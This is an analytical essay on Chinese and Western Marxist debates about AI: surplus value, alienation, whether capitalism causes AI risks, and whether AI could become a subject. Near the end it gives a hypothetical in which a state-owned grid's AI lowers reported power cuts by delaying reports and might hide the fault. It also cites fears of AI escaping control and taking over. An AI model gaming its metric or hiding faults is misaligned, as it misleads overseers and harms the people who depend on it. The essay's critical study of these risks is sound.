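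Zichen Song, a computer scientist at universities in South Korea and China, gives a general formula for surplus value in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026): s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L. Here L is the total amount of work, α is the share AI has taken over, φ is the value an hour of labor creates, and w is the wage for that hour. In the example, L is 400, α is 0.75, φ is 1 and w is 0.5, so s is 50. As α approaches 1, s approaches zero. Song explicitly assumes that AI creates no value, so the formula shows what follows from that assumption but is not evidence for it.

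The example also assumes that all the constant capital is used up in the year, every hour of labor counts equally, workers always get half of the new value, and no new jobs appear. Its firms spend 300 hours' worth of capital to save 150 hours' worth of wages, which no firm would do unless output also rose. But even if the AI cost only 120 hours' worth, which would make switching worthwhile, the profit rate would still fall to about 6.5%.

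The most important assumption is that the original 600 hours of constant capital keep their value. If AI also makes buildings and machinery cheaper to produce, c may shrink and the profit rate may recover. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if firms adopt only methods that lower their costs, and real wages stay the same, the general profit rate will not fall. Someone can therefore accept Marx's theory of value without expecting automation to lower the profit rate.

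### How a firm without workers can profit

A single firm could replace all its workers with AI and still make money. Marx accepted this in the third volume of *Capital*, where he imagines a capitalist who employs nobody. He says this capitalist profits from unpaid labor just as one who spends everything on wages does.

His explanation is that investors move their money to wherever profits are higher, until profit rates are roughly equal. Imagine two firms, each with capital worth 500 hours of labor. One has no workers and creates no surplus value. The other spends 300 hours on machines and materials and 200 on wages, and its workers create 200 hours of surplus value. If competition equalizes profit rates, each firm makes a profit of 100 hours. The automated firm sells goods worth 500 hours for 600, and the other sells goods worth 700 hours for 600, so 100 hours of surplus value move through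 prices from the firm with workers to the automated one.

A firm can also profit from being the first to automate. If its rivals need two hours to make a chair and it needs one, it can charge nearly the two-hour price until they catch up. According to a book excerpt on Oxford University Press's blog (2017), machines are a source of extra surplus value for capitalists, who wrongly infer that machines are a source of value.

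A profitable AI company therefore does not refute Marx, but this makes his theory hard to test on any one firm. An economy with no workers would be a better test, and the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev considered one in 1898. He imagined machines that make all goods, including new machines, without human labor. If the machines produce more than they use up, their owners end the year with more than they had at the start. A Marxist can call this gain wealth rather than value, since nobody worked for it. That is consistent, but it means the owners can keep getting richer while their profit rate, measured in labor hours, is zero.

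### Yu Tianyu on the case against Marx

Yu Tianyu (2025), a professor at Jilin University's School of Marxism, answers the critics in *Rethinking Marx's Labor Theory of Value against the Challenge of AI* (人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思). He first sets out their case. A capitalist ends up with more money than he spent on production, although every purchase and sale exchanges equal values. Marx's explanation is that workers create more value than they cost. Without workers, the critics argue, the capitalist must either be selling goods above their value, which breaks the rule of equal exchange, or getting surplus value from the AI itself.

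Yu replies that the workers have not gone. He thinks the critics make three mistakes.

They overlook the shift from physical to mental labor. AI replaces people on the assembly line, but other people develop and run it, and Marx counts an hour of complex labor as several hours of simple labor. In the example above, if the remaining 100 hours were engineers' work and each counted as four, new value would still be 400 and profits might not fall at all. But someone has to explain why each hour counts as four and not two. If Marxists can choose the number after they see the profits, no result could count against the theory.

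The critics also confuse concrete with abstract labor. Concrete labor is work of a particular kind, such as sewing, and makes something useful. Abstract labor is the same work considered simply as human effort, and creates value. Yu says that AI has only changed the concrete labor, so that people who used to make things now manage the AI that makes them. Work that disappears from one factory continues elsewhere in society. This is a good reply to someone who points to an unmanned factory, but it does not work if AI takes every job, because on Yu's account concrete and abstract labor are aspects of the same work and would disappear together.

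Finally, the critics mistake AI for a producer. Yu says AI is a commodity when a developer sells it, and then capital and a means of production when a firm uses it. Human labor made it, and it cannot create itself. He adds that AI cannot become a real producer "at least at the present stage", but his abstract says, without this qualification, that AI cannot fundamentally replace human beings. The qualified claim is easier to defend, but it would fail if AI systems began to develop their own successors.

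Yu also considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability across many fields, that no longer needs people to develop it. As long as people work somewhere in the economy, the owners of automated firms share in the surplus value those people create. If nobody works anywhere, AI has replaced people as producers but not as consumers. Capital would then sell to itself, its value could not grow, and capitalism would collapse. Yu adds that Marx's theory would by then have finished its historical task.

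On this view, full automation would not refute Marx's theory. The theory is about societies in which people work to produce goods for exchange, so it would no longer apply.

### What Wang Shuixing thinks is at stake

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Marx's Labor Theory of Value* (人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思), Wang Shuixing (2021), of Jiangxi Normal University, writes that accepting that AI completely replaces human labor means denying the labor theory of value, and therefore the foundations of classical Marxism. He says that a scientific view of AI matters partly because it strengthens belief in Marxism.

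This would be a bad argument about AI. It would conclude that engineers cannot build AI that fully replaces people because Marx's theory would be false if they did. Wang may only mean to explain why the question is important to Marxists. That would be reasonable, although Yu shows that a Marxist could accept full replacement and keep the theory. The sentence is not evidence that anyone prevented Wang from reaching another conclusion, but he needs his other arguments to show that AI cannot fully replace people.

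One objection cites a January 2020 ruling by a court in Shenzhen that an article generated by AI counted as a copyrighted work, the first such ruling in China. Wang replies that the copyright belongs to the program's owner, so the ruling does not show that AI creates value. He is right, but copyright law was unlikely to settle whether AI creates value.

Wang also argues that truly unmanned factories do not exist. The factory floor may be empty, but engineers work in the control and research centers, and people supply the data and the purposes. This was a good point about the factories of 2021. He expects AI to depend on engineers "for a fairly long time", but this forecast does not show that AI must always depend on them.

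Wang's argument from consumption is weaker. If AI replaced the workers and bought nothing itself, only the rich could buy the goods, and production would soon stall. Yet firms worldwide keep adopting AI. Wang says the only reasonable explanation is that labor still creates the value. A simpler explanation is that AI has replaced only some workers, and the others still have wages to spend.

Wang says that an AI able to replace people completely might well develop an anti-human "consciousness", and that producers might not want to use it. That would be a good reason not to build such an AI, but it does not show that building one is impossible or that it would create no value.

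Wang also concedes more than his opening suggests, because he expects that AI may one day completely replace the work people do to survive, leaving them free for science, art and education. Nearly all the paid work that creates value in Marx's theory is work of this kind, so Wang accepts that AI may take over nearly all of it. He calls this the liberation of labor, but denies that people would have nothing left to do.

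### Marxists outside China

Marxists elsewhere have also asked why labor should be special. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright (2021) argues that human labor alone is the ultimate cause of profit. In a later reply to critics, he writes that "Humans have universal causal powers. Machines have particular causal powers." Even if robot taxi drivers were clever enough to notice new market opportunities, he says, only people could reprogram them, replace them with better ones, or scrap them for a new kind of transport.

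This reason makes Marx's theory depend on what machines can do. A general AI that could do everything on Wright's list would have universal powers too, and by his reasoning it should be able to create value.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff accept that conclusion in *Inhuman Power* (2019). According to the review essay *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, they define AI as the ability to draw reasonable generalizations from limited data in a limited time. They think the AI of their day approached human abilities only in narrow fields, but that an AGI could have labor-power and so create value.

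Ability alone may not be enough, though. A slave can do anything a wage worker can, but the owner buys the slave outright, like a machine. The Chinese Marxist Huang Zaisheng discusses a version of the view in which AI would have to be "proletarianized", with needs of its own and a wage to meet them. In *Large Model Production and the Contemporary Interpretation of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, he objects that capitalism could then go on forever without any people. The argument isn't wrong just because a Marxist may find that conclusion unwelcome. Huang's better objection is that value is a relation between people, and that including machines changes what "value" means.

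That objection means that nothing AI does could count against Marx's theory. But if "value" is defined as something only people can create, then the claim that AI creates none is not evidence about what AI can do.

In *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, the American philosopher George Caffentzis looks for an explanation that would hold even if machines could copy every positive quality of human work. If those qualities created value, such machines would create it too. He therefore traces value to a negative quality, people's ability to refuse to work.

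The claim that machines create no value fits Marx's account of surplus value quite well. Someone who buys a sewing machine knows roughly how much sewing it will do. But an employer who hires a tailor buys eight hours of the tailor's ability to work, and how much work gets done depends partly on whether the tailor slows down, asks for more money or goes on strike.

Huang replies that the power to refuse is of no use to workers who can no longer sell their labor. That is true, but Caffentzis was explaining where value comes from, not how workers could keep their jobs. A harder question for Caffentzis is whether AI could also refuse. Language models already decline some requests, but they do so because developers trained them to, as a washing machine stops when someone opens the door. Workers strike because they want something. Caffentzis's answer therefore seems to need the same premise as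 Yuan Wei's, that AI has no needs or interests of its own.

### Whether AI will end value production

Huang quotes Wang's warning about full replacement and rejects two responses to it. He thinks people who simply declare Marx obsolete are not worth arguing with, and he criticizes Marxists who are content to repeat the textbooks. He still counts AI as constant capital, which creates no value, and calls it a "production proxy" that works under human supervision. But he expects it to displace so much living labor that production for exchange falls into disorder and finally collapses.

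The idea of a collapse goes back to the *Fragment on Machines*, where Marx wrote that production based on exchange value would break down once machinery had made direct labor unimportant. Michael Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, warns against accepting this claim uncritically. He thinks it comes from a one-sided idea of crisis and poorly developed basic concepts, and that Marx overcame both in *Capital*. If Heinrich is right, this passage is not a good enough argument for predicting a collapse.

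Song argues that living labor will disappear only if firms adopt AI faster than new kinds of work appear, and that what AI can do is only an upper limit on what firms actually use it for. This claim is more careful than Huang's, and researchers could eventually test it against employment data.

In *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'* (2026), Te Li, an economist at Yunnan Open University, does not expect a collapse. He argues that digital technology confirms Marx's theory and changes only the forms that labor takes. He cites a 2020 World Economic Forum forecast that automation would eliminate 85 million jobs by 2025 while 97 million new ones appeared. But Li also describes workers and intelligent machines as "mutually constituted subjects", and says that when likes decide what a video creator earns, the measure of value has moved from labor time to users' attention.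 If that were literally true, the labor theory of value would already have failed for those videos. Li does not make the alternative argument that creators receive a share of surplus value produced elsewhere, as the owner of a workerless factory does.

Some Chinese Marxists welcome cheap industrial AI as the material basis for abolishing value, according to the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) in *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, who does not name them. In their view, goods would become so plentiful that they cost almost nothing. They think capitalist countries cannot go that far because profits would vanish, but that China can because its state puts long-term goals first.

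Yu gives a reason to doubt that this would be easy. He says Marx's theory describes commodity production in general and applies to China's socialist market economy too. If so, its account of profit applies to a Chinese firm that sells its goods on a market as much as to an American one. The state could keep automated factories running without a profit, but it would then have to decide who gets the goods, a question Varoufakis also leaves open.

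## Whether alienation comes from AI or from capitalism

Marx thought that machinery dominated workers because of private property and wage labor, and that it would stop doing so when these ended. A Marxist who takes the same view of AI will expect it to oppress people under capitalism and serve them under socialism. In December 2020 the philosopher Sun Weiping, of Shanghai University, argued instead in the flagship journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that AI itself was becoming a power over the people who made it. Other Chinese Marxists blame capitalism, and some of them conclude that China has little to fear from AI.

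### Sun Weiping's "new alienation"

Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, the English version of the article, describes AI as a revolutionary but immature technology that is developing into "a new external alien force" as it changes society. He writes that society now runs on intelligent technology, which openly or covertly dominates people and turns them into its "vassals" and "slaves". Intelligent systems also keep taking over jobs. The people Sun calls the "digital poor" lose the opportunities and sense of worth that work gave them, the world economy has no place for them, and their lives become "empty and absurd". Robots also blur the line between human and machine, which unsettles the belief that human beings are the conscious agents in the world.

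Only part of this is alienation as Marx described it in 1844. Marx's factory worker suffers because a firm needs his labor and keeps what he makes, whereas Sun's digital poor suffer because no firm needs them. They make nothing that a firm could take, and they miss the work that Marx's workers shunned. The worry about robots is even further from Marx's account, since a person doesn't obviously lose anything when a machine comes to resemble her. A worry that people will let machines decide for them and gradually stop acting as agents would be closer.

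Sun uses "alienation" much as Zhou Yang did in 1983, for any case where people's own product comes to rule them. In Sun's abstract, the ruling power is AI, and he does not mention capital. This departs from Marx, who argued that only another person could be the alien power over the worker.

*Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era* (基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系; Wang Yaqi, 2026) summarizes a 2023 article by Sun that classifies the relations people and AI might have. AI could be a tool, a servant, a friendly god, a competing enemy, a partner or a successor, or it could merge with people into a new form of life. The list gives little indication of which outcome is likely, but it does treat machines more capable than their makers as a possibility that philosophers should think about.

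To remedy alienation, Sun wants philosophers to develop a new theory of it, and he wants people to build an ideal society, evolve themselves, and create an "ecological system" in which humans and intelligent machines evolve together. His goal, like Marx's, is the free and all-round development of human beings. Because Sun is a Marxist, his ideal society presumably takes ownership into account. But he also asks for changes in people and machines, which would be unnecessary if ownership were the whole problem. He doesn't say what should happen when evolving together suits humans better than machines, or machines better than humans.

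### Wang Shuixing's "new confirmation"

Wang Shuixing (2022), who had defended the labor theory of value a year earlier, answers Sun in the title of his next paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* (人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”). The word "confirmation" comes from Marx's idea that people confirm their powers in what they make. Wang argues that AI confirms these powers on a new scale. It takes over dull and heavy work and leaves people the work that needs intuition, taste, feeling and imagination. It also enriches social relations, which Marx identified with the human essence. His example is the smartphone, which connects its owner to the whole world.

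This does not yet answer Sun's argument, because the machines in Marx's *Fragment* also confirmed human powers and still dominated the workers. A technology can show what humanity is capable of while making many people's lives worse. Wang Shuixing makes this distinction harder to draw by arguing that, because all technology is human technology, the human essence develops in whatever way technology does. He applies this even to genetic engineering, writing that people could one day design the next generation to their own wishes. On this premise, almost any new machine would count as human progress, even one that left most people worse off.

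He accepts that this can happen, but he blames capital. In his view, workers replaced by AI become superfluous under capitalism, but in a society organized around labor they gain the free time he described in 2021. He therefore calls the new alienation an "episode" in the advance of history.

Wang Shuixing groups Sun's thesis with four other "doomsday" theories: the singularity (a point after which machines outstrip human intelligence), the end of humanity, the rise of a useless class, and absolute unemployment. He calls these four "seriously counterfactual" risks, citing the British sociologist Anthony Giddens for the term. Giddens used "counterfactual" for dangers such as nuclear war, which people cannot learn about from experience because by then it would be too late. That is a reason to think about such dangers in advance, but Wang Shuixing uses the term to set the four risks aside.

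His other reasons are that history moves forward overall, and that people who can create AI can certainly create institutions to govern it. But history can move forward overall and still include a disaster, and people who can build something cannot always control it. Physicists built an atomic bomb in about three years, but eighty years later governments have still not found a way to eliminate the danger. Even if people can design such institutions, they might set them up too late.

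Wang Shuixing says AI will end wage labor and the capitalist class that lives by it. Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Wang adds that the "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism. He expects capitalists to use AI to exploit workers more harshly and less visibly, but thinks the workers' faster liberation will compensate for this. The workers who are liberated may well not be the ones who were exploited.

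By the end of the paper, the two philosophers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wang Shuixing concedes that AI alone will not end the alienation that its use creates, and that people must also change the institutions under which they use it. He writes that alienation will persist throughout the transition to communism. China officially regards itself as being at an early stage of that transition, so his claim seems to imply that alienation can exist in China, the view for which Wang Ruoshui lost his job. Wang Shuixing also warns that relying too heavily on immature AI could have severe and unforeseeable consequences. Public hospitals could make that mistake as easily as private ones.

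He also complains that scholars who blindly follow Western academic discourse lack confidence and originality. The complaint is less useful, because it doesn't bear on whether the fears are justified, and Sun took his central concept from Marx.

### The argument from the mode of production

Wang Shuixing relies on the claim that capitalism, not AI, is the source of the trouble, which Yuan had argued directly in 2021. Yuan thinks optimists and pessimists both mistakenly look at single effects, such as a faster diagnosis or a lost job, and overlook the cause. AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which depends on who owns it and what their society values. Ownership is part of the mode of production, which, in historical materialism, also shapes a society's values. So the mode of production determines whether AI does more good than harm.

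Yuan expects AI under capitalism to put more people out of work than earlier machines did, because it can also do some mental work. The owners get richer, and may use AI and genetic engineering to turn themselves into a superior caste. Firms sell private data because everything is for sale. Yuan considers war the worst danger. Capitalist countries develop unevenly and their interests clash, so the threat of war will last as long as capitalism does. If they put AI into weapons, or combine it with nuclear weapons, humanity could destroy itself. Yuan says this is the real basis of Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might end the human race.

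When Yuan insists that AI cannot rule or destroy humanity, he means that it cannot do so by itself, because it cannot engage in practice. He concedes that people using AI might bring about the same result.

Under socialism, he says, society owns the means of production and uses them for everyone's benefit. Workers replaced by AI gain free time and do not become destitute. Individuals may still use AI to attack one another or commit crimes, but he considers these risks small, controllable and no threat to human survival. He concludes that China, as a socialist country, has an unmatched institutional advantage and has "fundamentally" resolved the major risks of AI.

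Even if Yuan's premises are true, his conclusion about China does not follow. He argues that how AI is used depends on whether the community or private persons own it, but some of China's best-known AI developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, are private companies. He could reply that the Chinese state can direct private firms. That may be true, but then the protection comes from state control rather than ownership, and capitalist states can regulate firms too. The danger of war is a worse problem for him. If capitalist states fight a nuclear war with AI weapons, people in China will die regardless of who owns the factories there. His own argument implies that this danger will last until capitalism has ended everywhere.

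Two further papers fill in the case against capitalism. Like Wang Shuixing's, they appeared in 马克思主义研究, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, between July 2021 and February 2022. In *From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox* (从机器悖论到智能悖论), Xiao Feng (2021) starts from Marx's observation that machines could have shortened the working day and in fact lengthened it. Xiao calls this the machine paradox, and finds five new versions of it in the capitalist use of AI:

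- Information becomes more valuable to society as more people share it, but platforms make money by keeping it to themselves.
- AI could make people cleverer, but those it replaces lose the chance to use their minds, and those who stay may only press buttons.
- AI should lighten work, but it fills people's leisure with unpaid labor, because their clicks and searches supply data.
- It creates wealth, most of which goes to a few technology companies.
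- It could free workers from the machine, but employers use it to watch them, in some cases with headbands that measure attention.

Xiao is at his best on particular cases, such as food delivery. A platform measures how fast its riders deliver and uses the results to raise the standard, so the harder they work, the more it demands of them. He also argues that workers are trapped, because they remain tools of production without AI and lose even that role with it. He says the only way out is to replace the capitalist system, because under socialism the wealth that AI produces belongs to society and nobody needs to fear losing a job to it.

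He presents the riders as an example of contemporary capitalism, but riders in Chinese cities work under the same kind of system. Either China's platforms are capitalist in the relevant sense or the paradox can occur without capitalism, and both possibilities weaken the claim that China already has the remedy.

In a footnote, Xiao discusses the fear that machines will enslave people. He observes that people want AI to be intelligent enough to help them, but then fear that it will be intelligent enough to rule them. He classes this as a technical paradox of AI rather than one of the social effects of capitalism covered in the rest of the paper. This classification is sensible, but it means his proposal to change the social system does not address the fear.

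Liu Haijun (2021), of Tianjin Normal University, tries to explain that fear in the same way as the others. In *The Civilizing Role of Artificial Intelligence and the Paradoxes of Its Development* (人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论), he describes paradoxes of employment, equality and subjecthood. AI saves labor but leaves workers without an income, creates wealth but widens inequality, and strengthens humanity's position in nature but threatens to replace humans. On the threat of replacement, he cites the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it told them how to control it. He also covers Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines will surpass human intelligence in 2045, and the warnings of Hawking, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

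Liu Haijun replies that without private ownership, people and states have no fundamental conflicts of interest and so do not threaten one another. Capital, he argues, will commit any crime for a large enough profit, and has moved from gunboats to nuclear weapons and drones. When capitalists compete using AI, they disregard the interests of workers, of society and even of their own class. He says the probability of losing control then "tends to infinity", presumably meaning that it becomes almost certain. He compares AI under these conditions to a demon that a sorcerer summons but cannot command, and warns that it could wipe out humanity.

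He is right that competition for profit gives firms a reason to take risks with other people's lives. But he also says that robots have no interests, and that only robots which people use and control can threaten humanity. This fits badly with the demon, which is dangerous because nobody controls it. He could drop the claim that only controlled robots are a threat, but he would then need a reason to think that only capitalists can lose control of a machine.

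### Which risks depend on the owner

Marxists in this debate conflate three claims: that capitalism may make AI more dangerous, that it may be the only source of the danger, and that socialism may remove the danger. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. The other two need much more evidence, and their plausibility depends on which risk is being discussed.

Unemployment is the harm that best supports the Marxist view. Losing a job is a disaster mainly for people who have no other income, and they have none because someone else owns the machines. Liu Haijun says that unemployment would stop being a problem if people had a secure income. If a town owned its automated factory in common, the former workers could live on what it produced. Taxes and public payments could achieve some of this without ending private ownership, so private ownership is a cause of the harm, but ending it is not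 the only possible remedy. An income would not fully answer Sun, who also worries that people without work will find their lives empty.

Liu Haijun also cites an estimate that AI will affect about 77% of China's employed population within twenty years, or about 66% if farm workers are excluded. He blames the resulting unemployment on capitalist private ownership. But he does not discuss wages and welfare in China, which determine whether those workers keep an income.

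Inequality of wealth also follows fairly directly from private ownership, since the returns from AI go to whoever owns it. Inequality of power can arise without private ownership. If a ministry ran every AI system in a country, no shareholder would profit, but the ministry's officials would know far more about the public than the public knew about them. Zhou Yang warned about this kind of power in 1983. Surveillance doesn't require private ownership either. A platform watches its users for profit, but a government may want the same records to collect taxes, catch criminals or silence critics.

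Error does not depend on a profit motive. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear power station, where a reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. Specialists had known for several years about a flaw in the control rods, but nobody had properly warned the operators. Public ownership did not prevent the accident, and official secrecy made it more likely. An AI system that runs a power grid or a hospital could fail for similar reasons under any owner.

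Competition between states is the risk that matters most for Yuan's argument, and the historical evidence is against him. China and the Soviet Union, which had both abolished most private ownership of industry and both had nuclear weapons, fought over their border in 1969. China invaded Vietnam, another socialist state, in 1979. These wars also contradict Liu Haijun's claim that states without private ownership have no fundamental conflicts. A defender could reply that none of the three countries was socialist enough, or that hostile capitalist powers had distorted their policies. But either reply would make the safety of socialism a prediction about a society that has never existed, while Yuan claims that China has an advantage now.

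A machine that escapes control is harder to judge, because there are no historical cases to go by. Suppose a state-owned electricity company trains an AI system to minimize the number of reported power cuts. The system learns that it can lower the number by delaying reports as well as by preventing cuts. Nobody in the company wanted this or profited from it. The engineers wanted fewer power cuts but measured only the reported ones, and a private company could have made the same mistake. An inspector would soon notice the delays, but a much more capable system with the same fault might hide it better and do more damage before anyone stopped it.

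Ownership would still make some difference. A firm competing with rivals has a reason to cut testing short, while a public body without rivals could wait. In practice, public bodies also have deadlines, and a government that fears falling behind another is competing too. The Marxist argument therefore identifies one of the pressures that make loss of control more likely, but it doesn't explain how engineers would make the system do what they want once that pressure was gone.

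### Work, platforms and self-aware machines

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still blame capital, but much of what they describe does not fit that explanation easily. *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度), by Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo of Fudan University (2025), looks at alienation in ordinary work and distinguishes four kinds of work that AI affects. People who develop AI hand over their results to the companies that employ them, and users hand over their data. People who work with the help of AI lose the power to make their own decisions. Where AI replaces people, dead labor takes the place of living labor. People who go online to relax produce data without noticing that they are working, so their working day has no clear end.

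Liu Weibing and Li add most to Marx in their account of AI-assisted work. Marx's factory worker had to keep up with a machine that contained no information about the job as a whole. The worker they describe takes guidance from a system that analyzes data and makes the decisions, which leaves the worker less to think about. They even say that AI machines are breaking through the boundary of the unconscious and becoming the subject of the labor process. Later they say that technology has no free will and no subjecthood. They probably mean only that the machine has taken over the worker's role, but their earlier statement goes further.

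The fourth kind is less convincing. A company can profit from the data when someone watches videos for an hour, but it is a stretch to call that hour work. Xiao makes the same assumption when he counts clicks as labor.

Liu Weibing and Li see some hope in open-source AI, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify. Their example is DeepSeek, which released several of its core technologies in early 2025. They admit that large companies can absorb open-source work because they have the most data, computing power and money. The example also complicates their theory, since DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, and it gave the technology away.

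Liu Weibing and Li look to the Chinese state for a real solution. They praise a national project that sends data from the east of the country to computing centers in the west, and say that it brings AI infrastructure into the public system and breaks capital's monopoly. Public computing centers might well weaken the largest firms, but a delivery rider's app works the same way whoever owns the infrastructure. Liu Weibing and Li seem to recognize this, because they also call for China to break the control of opaque algorithms over the labor process. China would not need to do this if its system had already overcome this kind of alienation.

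Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), of Nanjing University's School of Marxism, go further in *Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences* (社会生产的自动化及其后果). They write mostly about reification (物化), in which relations between people take the form of things, and only occasionally about alienation. In their history, the factory gave way to a "technological society", in which technology replaced capital as the main force shaping social life. They take this view from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who thought it useless to rail against capitalism because technology had made the modern world. In their account, AI now extends automation from making goods to arranging how people deal with one another.

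Hu and Wang take most of their evidence from daily life in China. A student who needs leave from class gets a teacher's approval on WeChat. The screenshot records that someone took responsibility, and the two don't need to talk. Shoppers on Taobao never run into anyone. People film an accident and post it before they think of helping. Everyone watches everyone else, and Hu and Wang describe the result as a high-pressure society with little closeness. They also joke that shops put customers under *shuanggui* (双规) by offering discount coupons that require them to appear at a set place by a set time. *Shuanggui* is a procedure the Communist Party used to detain its own officials for questioning.

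These are observations rather than measurements, but Hu and Wang still offer the best support for Sun's side of the dispute. If technology has replaced capital as the main force, a change of ownership would leave much of the problem in place, and their examples come from a country where the Communist Party has governed since 1949. They do not draw this conclusion. They end by calling for a different mode of production and a path to modernity unlike the West's, which they describe as a question of whether civilization survives. This is consistent with their argument, since a mode of production includes technology as well as ownership, but it is a much larger demand than Yuan's because China would have to change too.

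The newest fear appears in the paper by Wang Yaqi of Shandong Second Medical University. She imagines an AI that produces new knowledge by itself as it learns and becomes self-aware while carrying out human instructions. It might then surpass people and control them. She calls this the greatest threat AI poses to humanity, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that such a system could rewrite its own program and cause human extinction. She adds that people now worry more about AI escaping control than about losing their jobs.

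Wang Yaqi nevertheless gives the familiar diagnosis that the fault is in the social system and not in the technology. She writes that capital gave the machine its soul, and that Chinese socialism has a distinctive structural advantage. Blaming capital helps explain the exploitation of workers, which was Marx's subject, but not a machine turning against its makers because it has become self-aware, which could presumably also happen in a state laboratory. She also says that the idea of silicon-based life replacing carbon-based life exaggerates the threat, which is hard to reconcile with her own account of the greatest threat.

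Wang Yaqi's practical proposals are better than her diagnosis. She says that the inner logic of the technology needs attention as well as institutions. She wants engineers to turn "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, from an abstract principle into standards they can test. She wants the law to stop any AI whose risks are unacceptable, and she approves of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by how dangerous they are. None of these measures depends on who owns the system. She also writes that China must still turn its institutional advantage into an ability to govern AI, whereas Yuan had written five years earlier that socialism had already resolved the major risks.

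## The case that AI may become a subject

Wang Yaqi mentions a self-aware AI only briefly, in a paper mostly about capital. Other Chinese philosophers have made that possibility their main topic, and some Marxists partly agree with them. Xiao Feng, for example, allowed that the line between objectified and living labor can move.

Chinese Marxist philosophers who argue that AI may become a subject make three claims, which are easy to confuse because all of them use the word 主体 ("subject"). The first is that when a surveyor plans a flood barrier with the help of a language model, she and the model together are the subject who plans it, so the model shares in subjecthood through her. The second is that the model is becoming another subject, with purposes of its own that she will have to take into account. The third and boldest is that machines will replace people as the historical subject. Machines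 would then decide whether to build a barrier at all, and the people living behind it would have almost no say.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. The surveyor's new way of working shows that the model has changed her job, but she may still be the only one who wants the barrier. A second subject would not have to replace the first, since billions of human subjects already share the world.

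### People and models as one worker

In *From "Technological Empowerment" to "Human-Machine Integration"*, Wu Guolin and Li Xiaofen (2025) argue for shared subjecthood. Their term "knowledge-based living labor subject" means roughly a person whose living labor produces knowledge. They hold that large models show intentionality, autonomy and a capacity for valorization, and so have key features of the general intellect and of essential human powers. In their view, joining such a model with a worker unites passivity with agency, the static with the dynamic, and the transfer of value with its creation.

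Marx would assign the first half of each pair to the machine and the second half to the worker. If that is all Wu and Li mean, the model passes on old value, the surveyor adds new value, and Marx's theory needs no revision. But Marx uses "valorization" to mean the growth of capital through surplus value. If models could produce that growth themselves, an economy without workers could make a profit, and Zichen Song's formula would start from a false assumption. Wu and Li say that Marx's theory needs new development, which suggests they mean that models can do this.

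"Intentionality" is also ambiguous. Philosophers usually use it to mean that a thought or sentence is about something, such as a river, which is different from having intentions. A model's sentences are about things at least for the people who read them. But a model can write accurately about a flood without caring whether anyone drowns, so intentionality in the philosophers' sense does not answer Yuan Wei's objection that AI has no needs. Wu and Li may not have to answer it, because they describe a future in which models change what kind of worker a person is, and that could happen even if only the worker has needs.

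Wang Tian'en (2024), of Shanghai University, keeps people at the center and does not call AI a subject. *An Unfolding of Marx and Engels' Labor Theory in Information Technology* (马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开) takes up the old puzzle of why Marx and Engels wrote of liberating labor and even abolishing it, but also called it a person's first need. Wang Tian'en thinks they meant that people should abolish repetitive toil, which has less and less meaning for the person who does it, but need free and creative activity. As AI takes over the repetitive work, people can move to creative "information work", and labor regains its meaning.

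AI also does creative work, such as writing stories and proposing experiments. This is a smaller problem for Wang Tian'en's argument than it seems, because people can need to do creative work without being the best at it. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the strongest players since the 1990s. The argument does require that people have an income when nobody pays for their creative work, and that they still decide what to do with their lives. If machines took over those decisions too, people could lose their place as the historical subject, however creative they were.

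### Whether AI could take the throne

Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University who specializes in Marxism outside China, notes in *The Arrival of Post-Anthropocene Civilization and the Ultimate Question of ChatGPT* (后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问, 2023) that people regard themselves as the only animal that is conscious, speaks and reasons. He asks whether AI would push people off the "throne" and take it if AI came to have a humanlike consciousness without the limits of human memory and stamina.

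Wang Xingfu thinks that earlier technologies changed people's surroundings but not how they thought. Engineers worked on reaching other planets and scientists studied the atom and the cell nucleus, but civilization still depended on human brains that used natural language. Philosophers since Leibniz had tried to build an artificial language in which a machine could reason, but the result, symbolic logic, covered the relations between statements and left out most of what people want to say. ChatGPT works in natural language, so people can now converse with machines as well as with each other, and Wang thinks machines may later talk among themselves.

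He then argues that it is no exaggeration to say ChatGPT has humanlike consciousness, at least in appearance. He draws on the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer, who thought that speakers do not fully control the thinking that goes on in language. A writer deep in thought finds that the words come by themselves, and ChatGPT's words seem to come the same way. But the writer is aware of the words coming, and the comparison, which concerns only how sentences arise, leaves open whether ChatGPT is too.

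Wang Xingfu soon sets aside the question of whether AI can be a subject. He says that on the usual view ChatGPT is a thing, however marvelous. Hegel wrote that "substance is subject", but his absolute spirit was still partly a projection of human life. Wang Xingfu thinks a machine that could do what people do, and also what they cannot, would be different, and that it would be pointless to keep arguing about whether it was conscious or a subject. The important question would be whether people had made a thing that could escape their control completely. Yuan's reassurance that AI cannot rule people depends on the question that Wang Xingfu sets aside.

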